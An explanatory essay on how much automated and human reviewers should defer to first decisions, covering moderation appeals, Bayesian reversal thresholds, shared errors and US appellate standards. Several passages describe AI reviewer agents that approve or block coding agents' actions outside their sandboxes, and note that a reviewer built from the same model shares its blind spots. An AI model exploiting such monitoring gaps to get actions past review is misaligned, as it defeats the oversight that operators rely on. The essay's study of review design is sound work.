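# How Much an Automated Reviewer Should Defer to the First Decision

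## What deference is, and the forms that review takes

Deference means letting another party's decision stand when one would have decided differently. Anyone who checks another party's decision faces the question of how much to defer. Appeal courts check trial judges' rulings, replay officials check referees' calls, and online platforms check the removal of posts. AI systems increasingly do both jobs, making first decisions that people check and checking decisions made by people or other AI systems.

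A moderator at a social media company removes a post that quotes a violent group's slogan, deciding that it breaks the rule against praising such groups. The user who posted it appeals. An automated reviewer, a language model that receives the post and the rule, gives the moderator's decision no weight and estimates a 40 percent chance that the post broke the rule. On that estimate the removal was probably wrong, though not by a wide margin. Should the company restore the post?

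That depends on a rule the company must choose in advance. The moderator is the *first decision maker*, the person or system whose decision is open to review. The language model is the *reviewer*, the person or system that may uphold the decision, reverse it or send it back. A *standard of review* sets how wrong a first decision must appear before the reviewer may reverse it. If the company wants a reversal whenever the reviewer would have decided otherwise, the post goes back up. If the reviewer may correct only clear mistakes, the removal stands. The reviewer has then deferred, meaning that it has upheld a decision it would have made differently if it had judged the case on its own.

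Platforms face this choice on a very large scale. In October 2021, the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, accepted a request to examine the company's special review program for prominent users. Meta told the Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The Board pointed out that even 99 percent accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

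Legal writers often use "deference" more loosely. Lawson (2025), in *Then What?*, draws a working definition from the practice of US federal courts, in which a legal actor defers when it gives some weight to another actor's decision while doing its own job. That covers everything from polite respect to "absolute obeisance". It also covers a court that is simply persuaded by an agency's argument, and Lawson concedes that one might as well say courts "defer" to any private litigant who persuades them. Dotan (2019), in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, adopts a narrower definition from the legal scholar Paul Horwitz, in which deferring means following a determination that one might not have reached independently, so the term has no meaning where the two parties agree.

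The narrower sense is more useful for measuring deference. A reviewer that upholds 95 percent of removals might be deferring constantly or might agree with nearly all of them.

Dotan also distinguishes a reviewer who examines the merits, disagrees and upholds the decision anyway from one who declines to examine the merits, wholly or in part. An automated reviewer that works out its 40 percent and then upholds the removal leaves a record of disagreement that the company can later count and study, while one that never looks at the post leaves no such record.

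### The range of standards

The least deferential form is *de novo* review, in which the reviewer decides the case afresh and gives the first decision no weight. A slightly more deferential reviewer must consider the first decision and its reasons, but follows them only as far as they are persuasive. Under a more deferential standard, the reviewer presumes that the first decision is correct, and anyone who objects must overcome that presumption. Under a "clearly wrong" standard, the reviewer reverses plain mistakes but not decisions that are merely doubtful. Some standards are more deferential still and protect any decision that a reasonable person could have made. Complete deference means no review. In the United States, for example, no court may overturn a jury's acquittal in a criminal case.

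Reviewers may not be able to tell these standards apart very finely. Oldfather and Fernholz, in *Comparative Procedure on a Sunday Afternoon*, a study of American football's replay system as a form of appeal, quote the judge Richard Posner's view that judges actually make only one distinction, between "deferential and nondeferential review". Software is less limited. A company can set a reviewer that reports probabilities to reverse at 50, 75 or 95 percent, and the reviewer will apply the chosen threshold every time. The company still has to check whether the reviewer's 75 percent estimates turn out right three times in four.

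Designers sometimes set something like a standard of review without using the term. OpenAI uses an AI system to review every code change proposed inside the company. Its researchers chose to let the system miss somewhat more errors so that a larger share of its objections would be sound, reasoning that people bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. The effect resembles a deferential standard, since doubtful code passes unless the objection to it is strong.

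### What a standard of review leaves open

A platform that restores very few posts may look deferential for reasons that have nothing to do with its standard.

Few people may be able to ask for review, and even de novo review doesn't help those who can't. In most systems an affected party has to bring a *challenge*, a request for review, and the number of challenges is usually limited. Football coaches, for example, stake a timeout on each one. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those 230 had difficulty appealing, often because the platform gave them no instructions on how to start.

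The rules may also bar a reviewer from considering certain questions. Oldfather and Fernholz describe the standard of review as the depth of a reviewer's inquiry and the scope of review as its breadth. An appeal court generally considers only the material that the trial court had. Oldfather and Fernholz say that football's replay rules exclude judgment calls such as pass interference. In the moderation case, the company might let the reviewer ask whether the post praised the group, but not whether the rule against praise is sensible. The reviewer could have complete freedom to decide the first question while being barred from the second.

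Reviewers also differ in what they may do when they find a mistake. Some can substitute their own decision, some can send the case back for the first decision maker to try again, and some can only block, as with OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a feature of its coding agent Codex. When the agent wants to take an action outside its sandbox (the restricted area of files and network connections in which it runs), a separate reviewer agent approves or denies the request and gives a reason, but does not rewrite the request. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.

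Debates about appeals against algorithms tend to focus on these surrounding rules. Lyons and colleagues analyzed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics and drew from them a list of policy choices: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and whether the review is internal or external. The list does not include how wrong a decision must look before the reviewer changes it. Two platforms could therefore make the same choices on every item and still treat the person who wrote the removed post in opposite ways.

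### Learning to defer, and automation bias

Machine-learning researchers use "defer" in a different sense. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes systems that *learn to defer* as either making a prediction themselves or delegating the decision to a human expert, and traces the idea to papers from 2018 and 2020. In the 2020 version, by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, one component makes predictions and another, the "rejector", decides which cases to hand over. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) treats this kind of deferral as a routing problem.

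A platform could use such a system to remove obvious spam automatically and pass the post with the slogan to a moderator. Nobody has yet decided what to do with the post, so there is no first decision to uphold. The designers have to ask whether the model or the moderator is more likely to be right, and whether the moderator has time. Review begins after someone has made a decision and another person disagrees with it.

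*Automation bias* is closer to deference and easier to confuse with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The report describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. The bias also produces errors of omission, in which people miss problems the system failed to flag.

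A reviewer who defers has a view of the case, or a reason for not forming one, and follows a rule about what to do next. A reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's answer instead of forming a view. Both end up upholding the decision, so an observer can tell them apart only with a separate record of the reviewer's own judgment. Automation bias may not be limited to people. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the concept to language models that audit software for security flaws, and examines whether they rely too heavily on the assurances of a conventional scanning program.

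### Who reviews whom

Since either role can fall to a person or to an AI system, there are four pairings.

| First decision maker | Reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | An appeal court reviews a trial judge's findings |
| Person | AI | Baseball's automated system rules on a challenged ball or strike call |
| AI | Person | Meta's staff decide appeals against disabled accounts |
| AI | AI | OpenAI's reviewer agent approves or denies a coding agent's request |

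Most thinking about deference concerns people who review other people, and some of its assumptions come from that setting. Appeal courts, for example, defer to trial judges on the facts largely because the trial judge saw the witnesses. In baseball, by contrast, the automated reviewer has its own measurement of the pitch. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) stresses another difference: the automated ruling can overturn the umpire's, whereas most research on AI-assisted decisions concerns advice that a person may ignore.

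The moderation case described above also has an AI system reviewing a person, but on real platforms the roles are shifting. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the decisions that people still make, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

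The reviewer in such an arrangement may not be the better judge. According to The Decoder, Meta says its language models make 13 percent fewer errors than people when enforcing its content policies. If that holds for the cases people appeal, a human reviewer who reverses the model at every disagreement could make the results worse. But it may well not hold for them, because an average over all posts is weak evidence about the disputed ones. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, co-chairs of the Oversight Board, also warn in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They want independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating.

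In software development, AI systems now routinely review other AI systems. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace the user as the default reviewer of its coding agent's actions on most subscription plans. The check blocks risky actions, and control returns to the user if the agent cannot make progress. OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. A reviewer built from the same model as the first decision maker may be prone to the same mistakes, and its agreement is then weak confirmation. Appeal courts face a milder form of this problem.

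### Evidence and protection

A reviewer can have two distinct kinds of reason to uphold a decision that it would have made differently. Much of the confusion about deference comes from mixing them.

The first decision may be evidence. Suppose the company knows that its moderators get removals of this sort right nine times in ten, and the reviewer's 40 percent estimate didn't account for that. Once the reviewer accounts for it, it may well conclude that the post probably did break the rule, and uphold the removal because the removal now looks correct. The *evidential weight* of a first decision is the weight it deserves as evidence of the correct answer.

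A first decision may also have *entrenchment*, which is protection beyond its weight as evidence. Suppose instead that the reviewer has already taken into account the moderator's record and everything else it knows, and still finds a 70 percent chance that the removal was wrong. The company has told it to reverse a removal only when that chance reaches 95 percent, because restoring posts and then removing them again annoys users and takes up staff time. So the removal stands, although it is probably a mistake.

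Lawson lists six classes of reason for deferring, and they divide fairly well along this line. One is that somebody else is better placed to find the right answer, which is a matter of evidence. The other five are the legitimacy of the first decision maker, prudence, strategy, saving time and money, and a command from a higher authority. Legitimacy can belong on either side, since people sometimes regard a decision maker as legitimate because it tends to be right. But legitimacy need not depend on accuracy, because people sometimes look for what Lawson calls "a right answerer rather than a right answer".

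Courts have a long history of moving between the two. *Deference Realities* (2026) describes an early period in which the US executive's reading of a statute could inform judges' opinions without superseding them, and then a line of cases after 1937 in which courts treated some agency readings as binding. Strauss, in *"Deference" Is Too Confusing* (2012), complains that judges use one word both for "obey" and for "respectfully consider". He would speak of the "weight" of an agency's opinion where the court decides the question for itself, and of an agency's "space" where Congress has handed the decision to the agency. (The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the precedent behind the second term, in 2024.)

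Strauss also notices that we can tell them apart by what happens when the first decision maker keeps changing its mind. An agency that vacillates loses weight, because its opinion is no longer much of a guide to what the statute means. Within its own space, it may change course and keep its authority if it explains the change. The same test applies to moderation. If the company discovers that its moderators remove a post on Monday and approve an identical one on Tuesday, the reviewer should give their decisions less weight as evidence, but a threshold that exists to save staff time need not change.

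An instruction to "reverse only if clearly wrong" does not specify the kind of reason behind it, and an automated reviewer could easily apply both kinds by accident. The company may have asked for clear error only because the moderator is usually right. If the reviewer also raised its estimate that the removal was right for that reason, and then demanded clear error, it would count the moderator's record twice and leave more mistakes in place than anyone intended.

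## The first decision as evidence: when upholding it reduces error

A reviewer can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to combine the moderator's record with its own reading of the post while counting the record exactly once. The theorem is simplest to use with odds. A probability of 75 percent, for example, is odds of 3 to 1.

Suppose a moderator has removed a post. Let N stand for the possibility that the post does not break the rule, so that the removal was wrong, and B for the possibility that it does. E is what the reviewer learns by examining the post, and D is the moderator's decision to remove it. The expression P(N | E, D) means the probability of N given both E and D. Then:

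P(N | E, D) / P(B | E, D) = [P(N) / P(B)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | B)] × [P(D | N) / P(D | B)]

The left side is the odds that the removal was wrong, given the reviewer's evidence and the moderator's decision. P(N) / P(B) is the base rate, the odds before anyone looks at this particular post. P(E | N) / P(E | B) compares how likely the reviewer's evidence would be if the post were innocent with how likely it would be if the post broke the rule. P(D | N) / P(D | B) makes the same comparison for the moderator's decision, and is the only place that decision enters the calculation. Giving E and D separate ratios assumes that the two parties' errors are independent given the truth. Among posts that break the rule, for example, the reviewer must be no more likely to misjudge the ones the moderator misjudged than the rest.

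Two simplifications make the formula easier to handle. Let half of all posts break the rule, so that the base rate drops out. And let the moderator be equally accurate on both kinds of post, with accuracy *a*. The moderator then removes an innocent post with probability 1 − *a* and an offending one with probability *a*. If the reviewer's confidence from its own evidence that the removal was wrong is *c*, the formula becomes:

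odds that the removal was wrong = [*c* / (1 − *c*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*]

These odds are better than even exactly when *c* is larger than *a*. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and reversing a decision does no harm in itself, the reviewer should reverse only when its confidence exceeds the first decision maker's accuracy.

A reviewer that is 90 percent sure from its own evidence that a moderator was wrong has odds of 9 to 1. If the moderator is right 85 percent of the time, those odds fall to about 1.6 to 1, and the reviewer is right in 61 percent of such disagreements. It should reverse the decision, but with much less than 90 percent confidence. If the moderator is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer is right in only 32 percent of disagreements, and reversing would introduce more errors than it corrects. A reviewer that is 97 percent sure would be right in 63 percent of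 disagreements with that moderator. In the case of the quoted slogan, the reviewer was only 60 percent sure that the removal was wrong. If the moderator is right nine times in ten, the chance that the removal was a mistake is 14 percent, and the post should stay down.

Deference of this kind can produce more accurate decisions than either party would make alone. For example, a reviewer might be 99 percent sure in half of its cases and 75 percent sure in the other half, while the moderator is right 85 percent of the time in both halves. If the reviewer always imposes its own view, 87 percent of final decisions are right. If it overrules the moderator only when it is 99 percent sure, 92 percent are right.

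The gain from deferring selectively comes entirely from variation in the reviewer's confidence. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, point out that weighted voting between only two parties can never beat the better of them, because the party with more weight wins every disagreement. A reviewer lets the company defer selectively if it reports well-calibrated probabilities, but not if it returns only "right" or "wrong".

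### Which accuracy to use

A single accuracy figure for the moderator can mislead in at least two ways.

A moderator's removals can deserve a different amount of deference from their decisions to leave posts up, because moderators may be better at avoiding one kind of mistake than the other. Suppose a cautious moderator removes 95 percent of posts that break the rule but also 20 percent of posts that don't. The reviewer needs to be about 83 percent sure before reversing one of this moderator's removals. A decision to leave a post up is much stronger evidence, since this moderator misses only 5 percent of posts that break the rule. The reviewer would need to be 94 percent sure before taking that post down.

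A reviewer can also easily count the base rate twice. Companies often measure a moderator's accuracy as the share of removals that are correct, which depends on how common offending posts are. Suppose 20 percent of posts break the rule and the moderator judges 90 percent of both offending and innocent posts correctly. Then 69 percent of removals are correct. Suppose also that, before considering the moderator's decision, the reviewer estimates a 70 percent chance that a removed post is innocent, and that this estimate already accounts for how rare offending posts are. Combining it with the moderator's 90 percent accuracy correctly gives a 21 percent chance that the removal was wrong. Using 69 percent instead gives 51 percent, so the reviewer restores the post.

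In either case the figure that matters is accuracy on posts like the disputed one, which may be well below the average.

### Adding costs

Reversals are rarely free. Someone has to notify the user, restore the post and perhaps explain the change to whoever reported it. Let *p* be the probability that the first decision is wrong, after the reviewer has taken the first decision into account. Let L be the loss from a wrong final outcome and *k* the cost of reversing. Upholding the decision costs *p*L on average. Reversing costs (1 − *p*)L + *k*, because the reversal may itself be a mistake and the company pays *k* either way. Reversal is cheaper when:

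*p* > 1/2 + *k* / (2L)

If a reversal does 40 percent as much harm as a wrong outcome, the threshold for reversing is 70 percent. If it does as much harm, the reviewer should never reverse.

Since *p* already includes the moderator's decision, the reviewer's own evidence must make it more than 70 percent sure for *p* to reach 70 percent. It must be 93 percent sure if the moderator is right 85 percent of the time, and 98 percent sure if the moderator is right 95 percent of the time. In the first case, a company could reasonably apply the 93 percent threshold to the reviewer's raw estimate or the 70 percent threshold to the combined one. Applying 93 percent to the combined estimate would count the moderator's decision twice, as described earlier.

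The two mistakes may also do different amounts of harm. Write U for the loss from upholding a wrong decision and V for the loss from reversing a right one. The reviewer should then reverse when:

*p* > (V + *k*) / (U + V)

Suppose *k* is zero and restoring a post that praises a violent group does five times as much harm as leaving an innocent post down. The reviewer should then restore the post only if *p* exceeds 5/6, or about 83 percent. If leaving an innocent post down is instead five times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1/6, so the reviewer should restore some posts even though their removal was probably right.

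Only *k* is entrenchment, because it alone protects a decision on the grounds that somebody has already made it. Unequal losses favor a particular outcome, whoever chose it. If a company requires 83 percent certainty before restoring a post because it fears propaganda, it should expect its moderators to apply the same standard when they first see the post. It should also let the reviewer quite freely reverse moderators' decisions to leave such posts up.

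These thresholds determine whether a second opinion is worth having. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved that the value of consulting a second party comes entirely from cases where its answer moves the probability across the threshold for action. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with an image classifier giving the first opinion and five radiologists the second. For each of five findings, they compared how much a radiologist's opinion improved the prediction with how much it improved the decision. When false alarms and missed findings carried equal losses, gains in prediction came with gains in the decision in all 25 pairings of a radiologist with a finding. When the loss from a false alarm was five times that from a missed finding, which put the threshold at 5/6, the radiologists' opinions added just as much to the prediction but never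 changed the action in 18 of the 25 pairings. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, about 97 percent of the actions stayed the same. So a company that sends its sharpest disagreements to a reviewer may be paying for opinions that cannot change the result.

### When the reviewer knows everything the first decision maker knew

The formula assumes that the moderator's decision is new evidence, but sometimes it isn't. Suppose the moderator had only the post and the rule, and the reviewer has both and gets everything from them that the moderator did. The moderator's decision then adds nothing. In the formula, P(D | N) and P(D | B) must now also be conditional on E, and once E is fixed they are equal, so their ratio is 1. A moderator's 95 percent accuracy would be no reason to defer, because the reviewer's own estimate already includes whatever made the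 moderator accurate.

An automated reviewer that is more accurate than the moderator on average may still learn something from the first decision, because the two can make different mistakes on the same file. The moderator may also have known things the reviewer does not, such as the user's earlier posts or how a slogan is used locally. In those cases, the first decision still deserves some weight.

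Kerrigan and colleagues worked at the favorable end of this range. Their method extends the Bayesian rule above to more than two possible answers. It combines a person's label for an image with a classifier's probabilities, weighting the label by how often people give it to each kind of object. In one example, a person labels a picture of a bear "dog", while the classifier gives "bear" a probability of 78 percent. The combined probability for "bear" is 74 percent, so the system overrules the person. On one set of images, people made errors 4.6 percent of the time, the classifier 6.1 percent, and the combination 2.9 percent. On a harder set with added visual noise, the rates were 10.0, 11.1 and 6.6 percent. The method assumes that the person and the classifier err independently given the truth, and Kerrigan and colleagues report that the dependence seemed fairly weak in both sets.

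Better classifiers can break that assumption. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that as a classifier approaches the best prediction anyone could make from the shared information, the same formula makes the combined probabilities less and less trustworthy. This happens because the formula treats the person's label as new evidence when it repeats information already reflected in the classifier's prediction. Their experiments on the noisy images supported this result. It becomes a practical problem if a company estimates a moderator's evidential weight with one reviewer model and keeps using that figure after upgrading to a stronger one.

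Information that only the person has creates the opposite problem. Nalisnick and colleagues also examined learning to defer, where the system has to identify the cases in which the person is the better judge. If the person relies on something the system cannot observe, the system may have no way to identify those cases. An automated reviewer deciding when to trust a moderator's local knowledge faces much the same problem.

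### Shared errors

Even when the first decision maker and the reviewer each have their own information, they may be prone to the same mistakes. For example, a sarcastic post may fool both a moderator and the reviewer. The table shows results for a first decision maker who is right 85 percent of the time and a reviewer that is right 90 percent of the time. In one column their errors are independent, and in the other they share many errors and are both right in 83 percent of cases.

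| | Independent errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.5% | 83% |
| Only the reviewer right | 13.5% | 7% |
| Only the first decision maker right | 8.5% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | 8% |
| Share of cases in dispute | 22% | 9% |
| Reviewer right, when they disagree | 61% | 78% |
| Agreed decisions that are wrong | 1.9% | 8.8% |

When the reviewer and the first decision maker share errors, the reviewer is more likely to be right when they disagree, because the first decision maker is rarely right where the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer therefore has less reason to defer. A company that looked only at disputes would find its reviewer right in 78 percent of them, but would miss the errors the two share.

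Shared errors do harm when the reviewer agrees with a wrong first decision. If errors are independent, agreement is strong confirmation, and fewer than one agreed decision in fifty is wrong, compared with nearly one in eleven if errors are shared. If the reviewer reverses at every disagreement, the final decisions are right 90 percent of the time in both columns, but the correction rate, the share of wrong first decisions that review puts right, falls from 90 percent with independent errors to 47 percent with shared errors. No standard of review can correct the other wrong first decisions, because a standard operates only where the two parties disagree.

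Shared errors also limit how much one party can safely learn from another. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, modelled a person who has a forecast and receives a second one from an AI system. If the person knows exactly how the two forecasts relate to each other and to the truth, any information in the second that is not already in the first will help. But suppose the person is unsure how good the second forecast is and wants a rule that can't do worse than ignoring it. In their main model, such a rule exists only if:

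γ < δ × *v*

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person thinks possible, δ is the smallest covariance the second forecast might have with the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in the person's own forecast that is error. The more the two parties err together, the better the second forecast must be, or the worse the person's own, before the person can safely use the second forecast. The same mathematics would apply to a reviewer that has its own view and receives a first decision of uncertain quality.

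Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models from 2025. The correlation between human and machine errors was 0.96 on a collection of questions about future events and 0.22 in 43 social science experiments. Part of the 0.96 correlation may reflect events that nobody could have foreseen, which count as errors for both sides. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but no other prompt made either correlation negative, and the resulting gain in accuracy was small. People and language models may share more errors than the experiments with images suggest.

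### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the company cannot, in general, avoid these problems by having both parties report well-calibrated probabilities and following whichever party is more confident. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, outcomes called 90 percent likely happen nine times in ten.

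They considered two or more parties that each give a calibrated probability, and fixed rules that turn those probabilities into a yes or no. They called a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party in every possible situation, which is a weak requirement. They proved that every reliable rule must follow the same party in all cases except ties and those where another party is completely certain.

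The proof constructs situations in which a given rule fails. Here is a small example with 173 removed posts, in which the rule "follow the more confident party" fails.

| Posts | Truth | Reviewer | Moderator | More confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Breaks the rule | 90% sure it is innocent | 85% sure it breaks the rule | Wrong |
| 153 | Innocent | 90% sure it is innocent | Certain it is innocent | Right |
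| 3 | Innocent | Certain it is innocent | 85% sure it breaks the rule | Right |

The moderator's column gives a judgment of each post on its merits, though some other process may have removed the innocent ones. Both parties are calibrated. The reviewer is 90 percent confident about 170 posts and right about 153 of them, while the moderator is 85 percent confident about 20 and right about 17. But every time the reviewer is 90 percent confident and the moderator disagrees, the reviewer is wrong. The rule leads to 17 mistakes, the same number as the reviewer makes, while the moderator makes 3. If we add another 173 posts with the roles swapped, each party makes 20 mistakes in total, and the rule leads to 34.

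This failure is possible because calibration covers all the cases in which a party states a given probability. It may not hold in the subset where the other party disagrees, and a standard of review matters only in that subset. The Bayesian rule avoids the theorem's result by assuming independent errors. If that assumption fails, "reverse when *c* exceeds *a*" can also do worse than both parties.

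Peng and colleagues suggest, based on the exception for certainty, that one party could make all the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The exception supports the "clearly wrong" standard only when the reviewer is completely certain, so a reviewer that is 95 or even 99 percent sure has no guarantee. The underlying result concerns the number of right answers in the worst case, so it doesn't imply that following the more confident party usually fails. It also applies only to rules chosen without data on how the parties behave together. A company that records its disputes and later finds out who was right can do better.

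How much data that takes depends on how consistently the two parties' confidence tracks the likelihood of an outcome. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied a person who has to learn from experience how to use a model's stated confidence. They assume that an outcome never becomes less likely when both the person and the model become more confident of it. The best policy is then a single cut-off on the model's confidence for each level of the person's own confidence. Where each cut-off falls depends on how serious each of the two possible mistakes is. If each side uses ten levels of confidence, the person has to learn ten cut-offs instead of a separate answer for each of a hundred combinations.

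### Looking at what happens in disputes

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, give a test that needs no assumption about independence. Suppose that decisions on which the two parties agree always stand. The combined result is then more accurate than either party alone if, and only if, the final decision is right in more than half of the disagreements where it matches the first party's decision and in more than half of those where it matches the second's. In a system of review, most reversals must therefore be right, and so must most of the disputed decisions left standing. A reviewer that reverses at every disagreement can't pass, because it leaves no disputed decisions standing and the combined result is exactly as accurate as the reviewer alone.

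They applied the test to seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions beat both the doctors' first answers and the AI system's in three of the seven.

In a study of knee scans, the radiologists' first answers were right 76 percent of the time and the simulated AI system's 80 percent. The final decisions reached only 77 percent. By the published counts, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 disputes and were right in 46 percent of them. They switched to the AI system's answer in 67 disputes and were right in 69 percent. They should have switched much more often. In a study of bowel lesions, the doctors' first answers were right 77 percent of the time and the AI system's 73 percent, and the final decisions reached 80 percent. When these doctors kept their own answer they were right in 79 percent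 of disputes, and when they switched they were right in 60 percent. (They sometimes also abandoned an answer on which they and the system agreed. A relaxed version of the theorem permits this if it helps at least as often as it hurts.)

By Campagner and colleagues' counts, doctors in all four unsuccessful studies kept their wrong answer more often than not when the AI system was right. These doctors protected their own first decisions more than the evidence justified. This seems to explain the failures better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

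### Appeals as a source of information

Most decisions reach the reviewer because someone challenged them. The challenge is also evidence, which the reviewer has so far not considered.

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, built an economic theory of appeals on the idea that people who lose a case often know whether the decision was mistaken. If those with good grounds appeal and the rest don't, the higher court hears only a small set of cases, many of them containing errors. Shavell argues that correcting errors this way can be cheaper than improving every trial. The theory also explains why legal systems let the losing party start an appeal instead of having the higher court pick cases.

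The theory depends on a condition that Shavell (1996) restates in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*: an appeal must cost more than it is worth to someone whose case was rightly decided, and less than it is worth to someone whose case was wrongly decided. Suppose getting a post restored is worth $100 to its author, and an appeal succeeds 80 percent of the time if the removal was wrong and 20 percent if it was right. An appeal is then worth $80 to a user whose post was wrongly removed and $20 to one whose post was rightly removed. If appealing takes $10 worth of time, both will appeal. Adding a $30 fee deters the second user but not the first. If appeals are too expensive even for people with good grounds, a subsidy can make appealing worthwhile for them but not for the others.

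A reviewer should defer less on appeal if wrongly treated users are more likely to appeal, even when some others appeal too. Suppose moderators are right in 90 percent of their removals, and 80 percent of wrongly treated users appeal but only 10 percent of the others do. Out of 1,000 removals, the reviewer would see 80 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so 47 percent of the appealed removals would be mistakes. With an even base rate, the reviewer should be 90 percent sure before reversing a decision in a random audit, but only 53 percent sure on appeal. An appeals system that relied on the moderators' overall accuracy would therefore defer far too much.

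In Shavell's model, the appeal judge looks only at what happened at trial and infers nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, considers this a fatal flaw. If only people with good grounds appealed, a rational judge would know it and reverse every time. Everyone who lost would then appeal, so an appeal would no longer indicate good grounds. Schwartz also objects that the model lets people choose whether to appeal but treats the number of trials as fixed, which makes appeals look more valuable relative to improving trials.

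Shavell answers that courts can forbid judges to draw the inference, and reports that teachers of civil procedure thought it would be unseemly for a judge to give the appeal itself as a reason for reversing. Schwartz doubts that judges would follow such a rule when breaking it would make their decisions more accurate. An automated reviewer can follow it more dependably, because its designers can leave the fact of the appeal out of its inputs. This would make decisions on current appeals less accurate in order to discourage weak appeals later. Where appeals are already cheap to file and common, many come from people with poor grounds, so the inference is weaker and ignoring it loses less accuracy.

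Examining an appeal also costs money, even when the decision stands. Shavell (2010) concludes from a later model, in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, that there should be no appeal when the chance of success is below a certain level. When the chance is in a middle range, the court should first review the appeal briefly to decide whether to hear it.

Review can prevent errors as well as correct them. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, shows that the threat of an appeal can lead decision makers to decide better, at little expense if they improve so much that hardly anyone needs to appeal. A reviewer that defers heavily weakens that threat. The calculations above omit this effect because they treat the first decision maker's accuracy as fixed.

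## Why appeal courts defer on some questions and not on others

American appeal courts have spent more than a century working out how wrong a trial judge must be before they may step in, and they have published their reasons. The threshold depends on the kind of question. Appeal judges will reverse a decision if they think the trial judge misread a statute, but they will usually let it stand if they think the judge believed the wrong witness.

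| What the appeal court reviews | Standard | When it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| A question of law, such as what a statute means | De novo | It would have answered differently |
| A trial judge's finding of fact, such as whether an employer was biased | Clear error | It has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake |
| A discretionary ruling, such as whether to admit a photograph as evidence | Abuse of discretion | No reasonable judge would have ruled that way, or the judge applied the wrong law |
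| A government agency's finding of fact after a formal hearing | Substantial evidence | No reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate |

The clear-error standard appears in *Rule 52* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2010), which covers cases a judge decides without a jury. An appeal court must not set aside findings of fact "unless clearly erroneous", whether they rest on testimony or other evidence. The test of a "definite and firm conviction" that a mistake has been made comes from *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.* (1948), an antitrust case in which the Supreme Court reversed the trial court because documents from the time contradicted the testimony of the companies' witnesses.

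The leading case on the standard is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). A 39-year-old schoolteacher, the only woman among eight applicants, applied to run a town's recreation program. The four men on the hiring committee voted for a 24-year-old man who had just graduated in physical education, and the one woman voted for the teacher. After a two-day trial, the judge found that the job involved much more than athletics, that the teacher was better qualified, and that the men were biased. The appeal court read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics, and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. It considered neither reading of the job implausible, and would have been inclined to uphold either one if a trial judge had chosen it.

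The Court described clear error in two ways that can give different answers. The first test is how sure the appeal judges are that the trial judge made a mistake, and the second is whether the finding was one of "two permissible views of the evidence". Suppose the appeal judges are 95 percent sure that a witness lied, but accept that a reasonable judge could have believed her. They would probably reverse under the first test but not under the second. Anyone who tells a reviewer to correct only clear mistakes has to decide which test they mean.

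In practice the bar for overturning a decision is high on either reading. Magnuson and Thumma (2024), in *Same as It Ever Was*, quote an appeal court's remark that, to be overturned, a decision must be more than "maybe or probably wrong" and must strike the judges as wrong "with the force of a five-week old, unrefrigerated dead fish". If "probably wrong" describes the judges' view after they have given the trial judge's opinion its due weight, the standard deliberately leaves probable mistakes in place.

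An appeal court may uphold a finding even when another court has found the opposite. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cooper v. Harris* (2017), a dispute over voting districts in North Carolina, a state court and a federal trial court had disagreed about the same district. The Supreme Court accepted that a finding is more likely to be plainly wrong if other judges disagree with it. But it upheld the federal court's finding, reasoning that clear-error review is based on the premise that evidence often supports two plausible views.

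The abuse of discretion standard works differently because many of the rulings it covers have no single right answer. A trial judge might give each side two hours to question a witness, or three, and an appeal court will accept either. Appeal judges can prefer a different choice without thinking the trial judge made a mistake, so deferring doesn't necessarily leave an error uncorrected.

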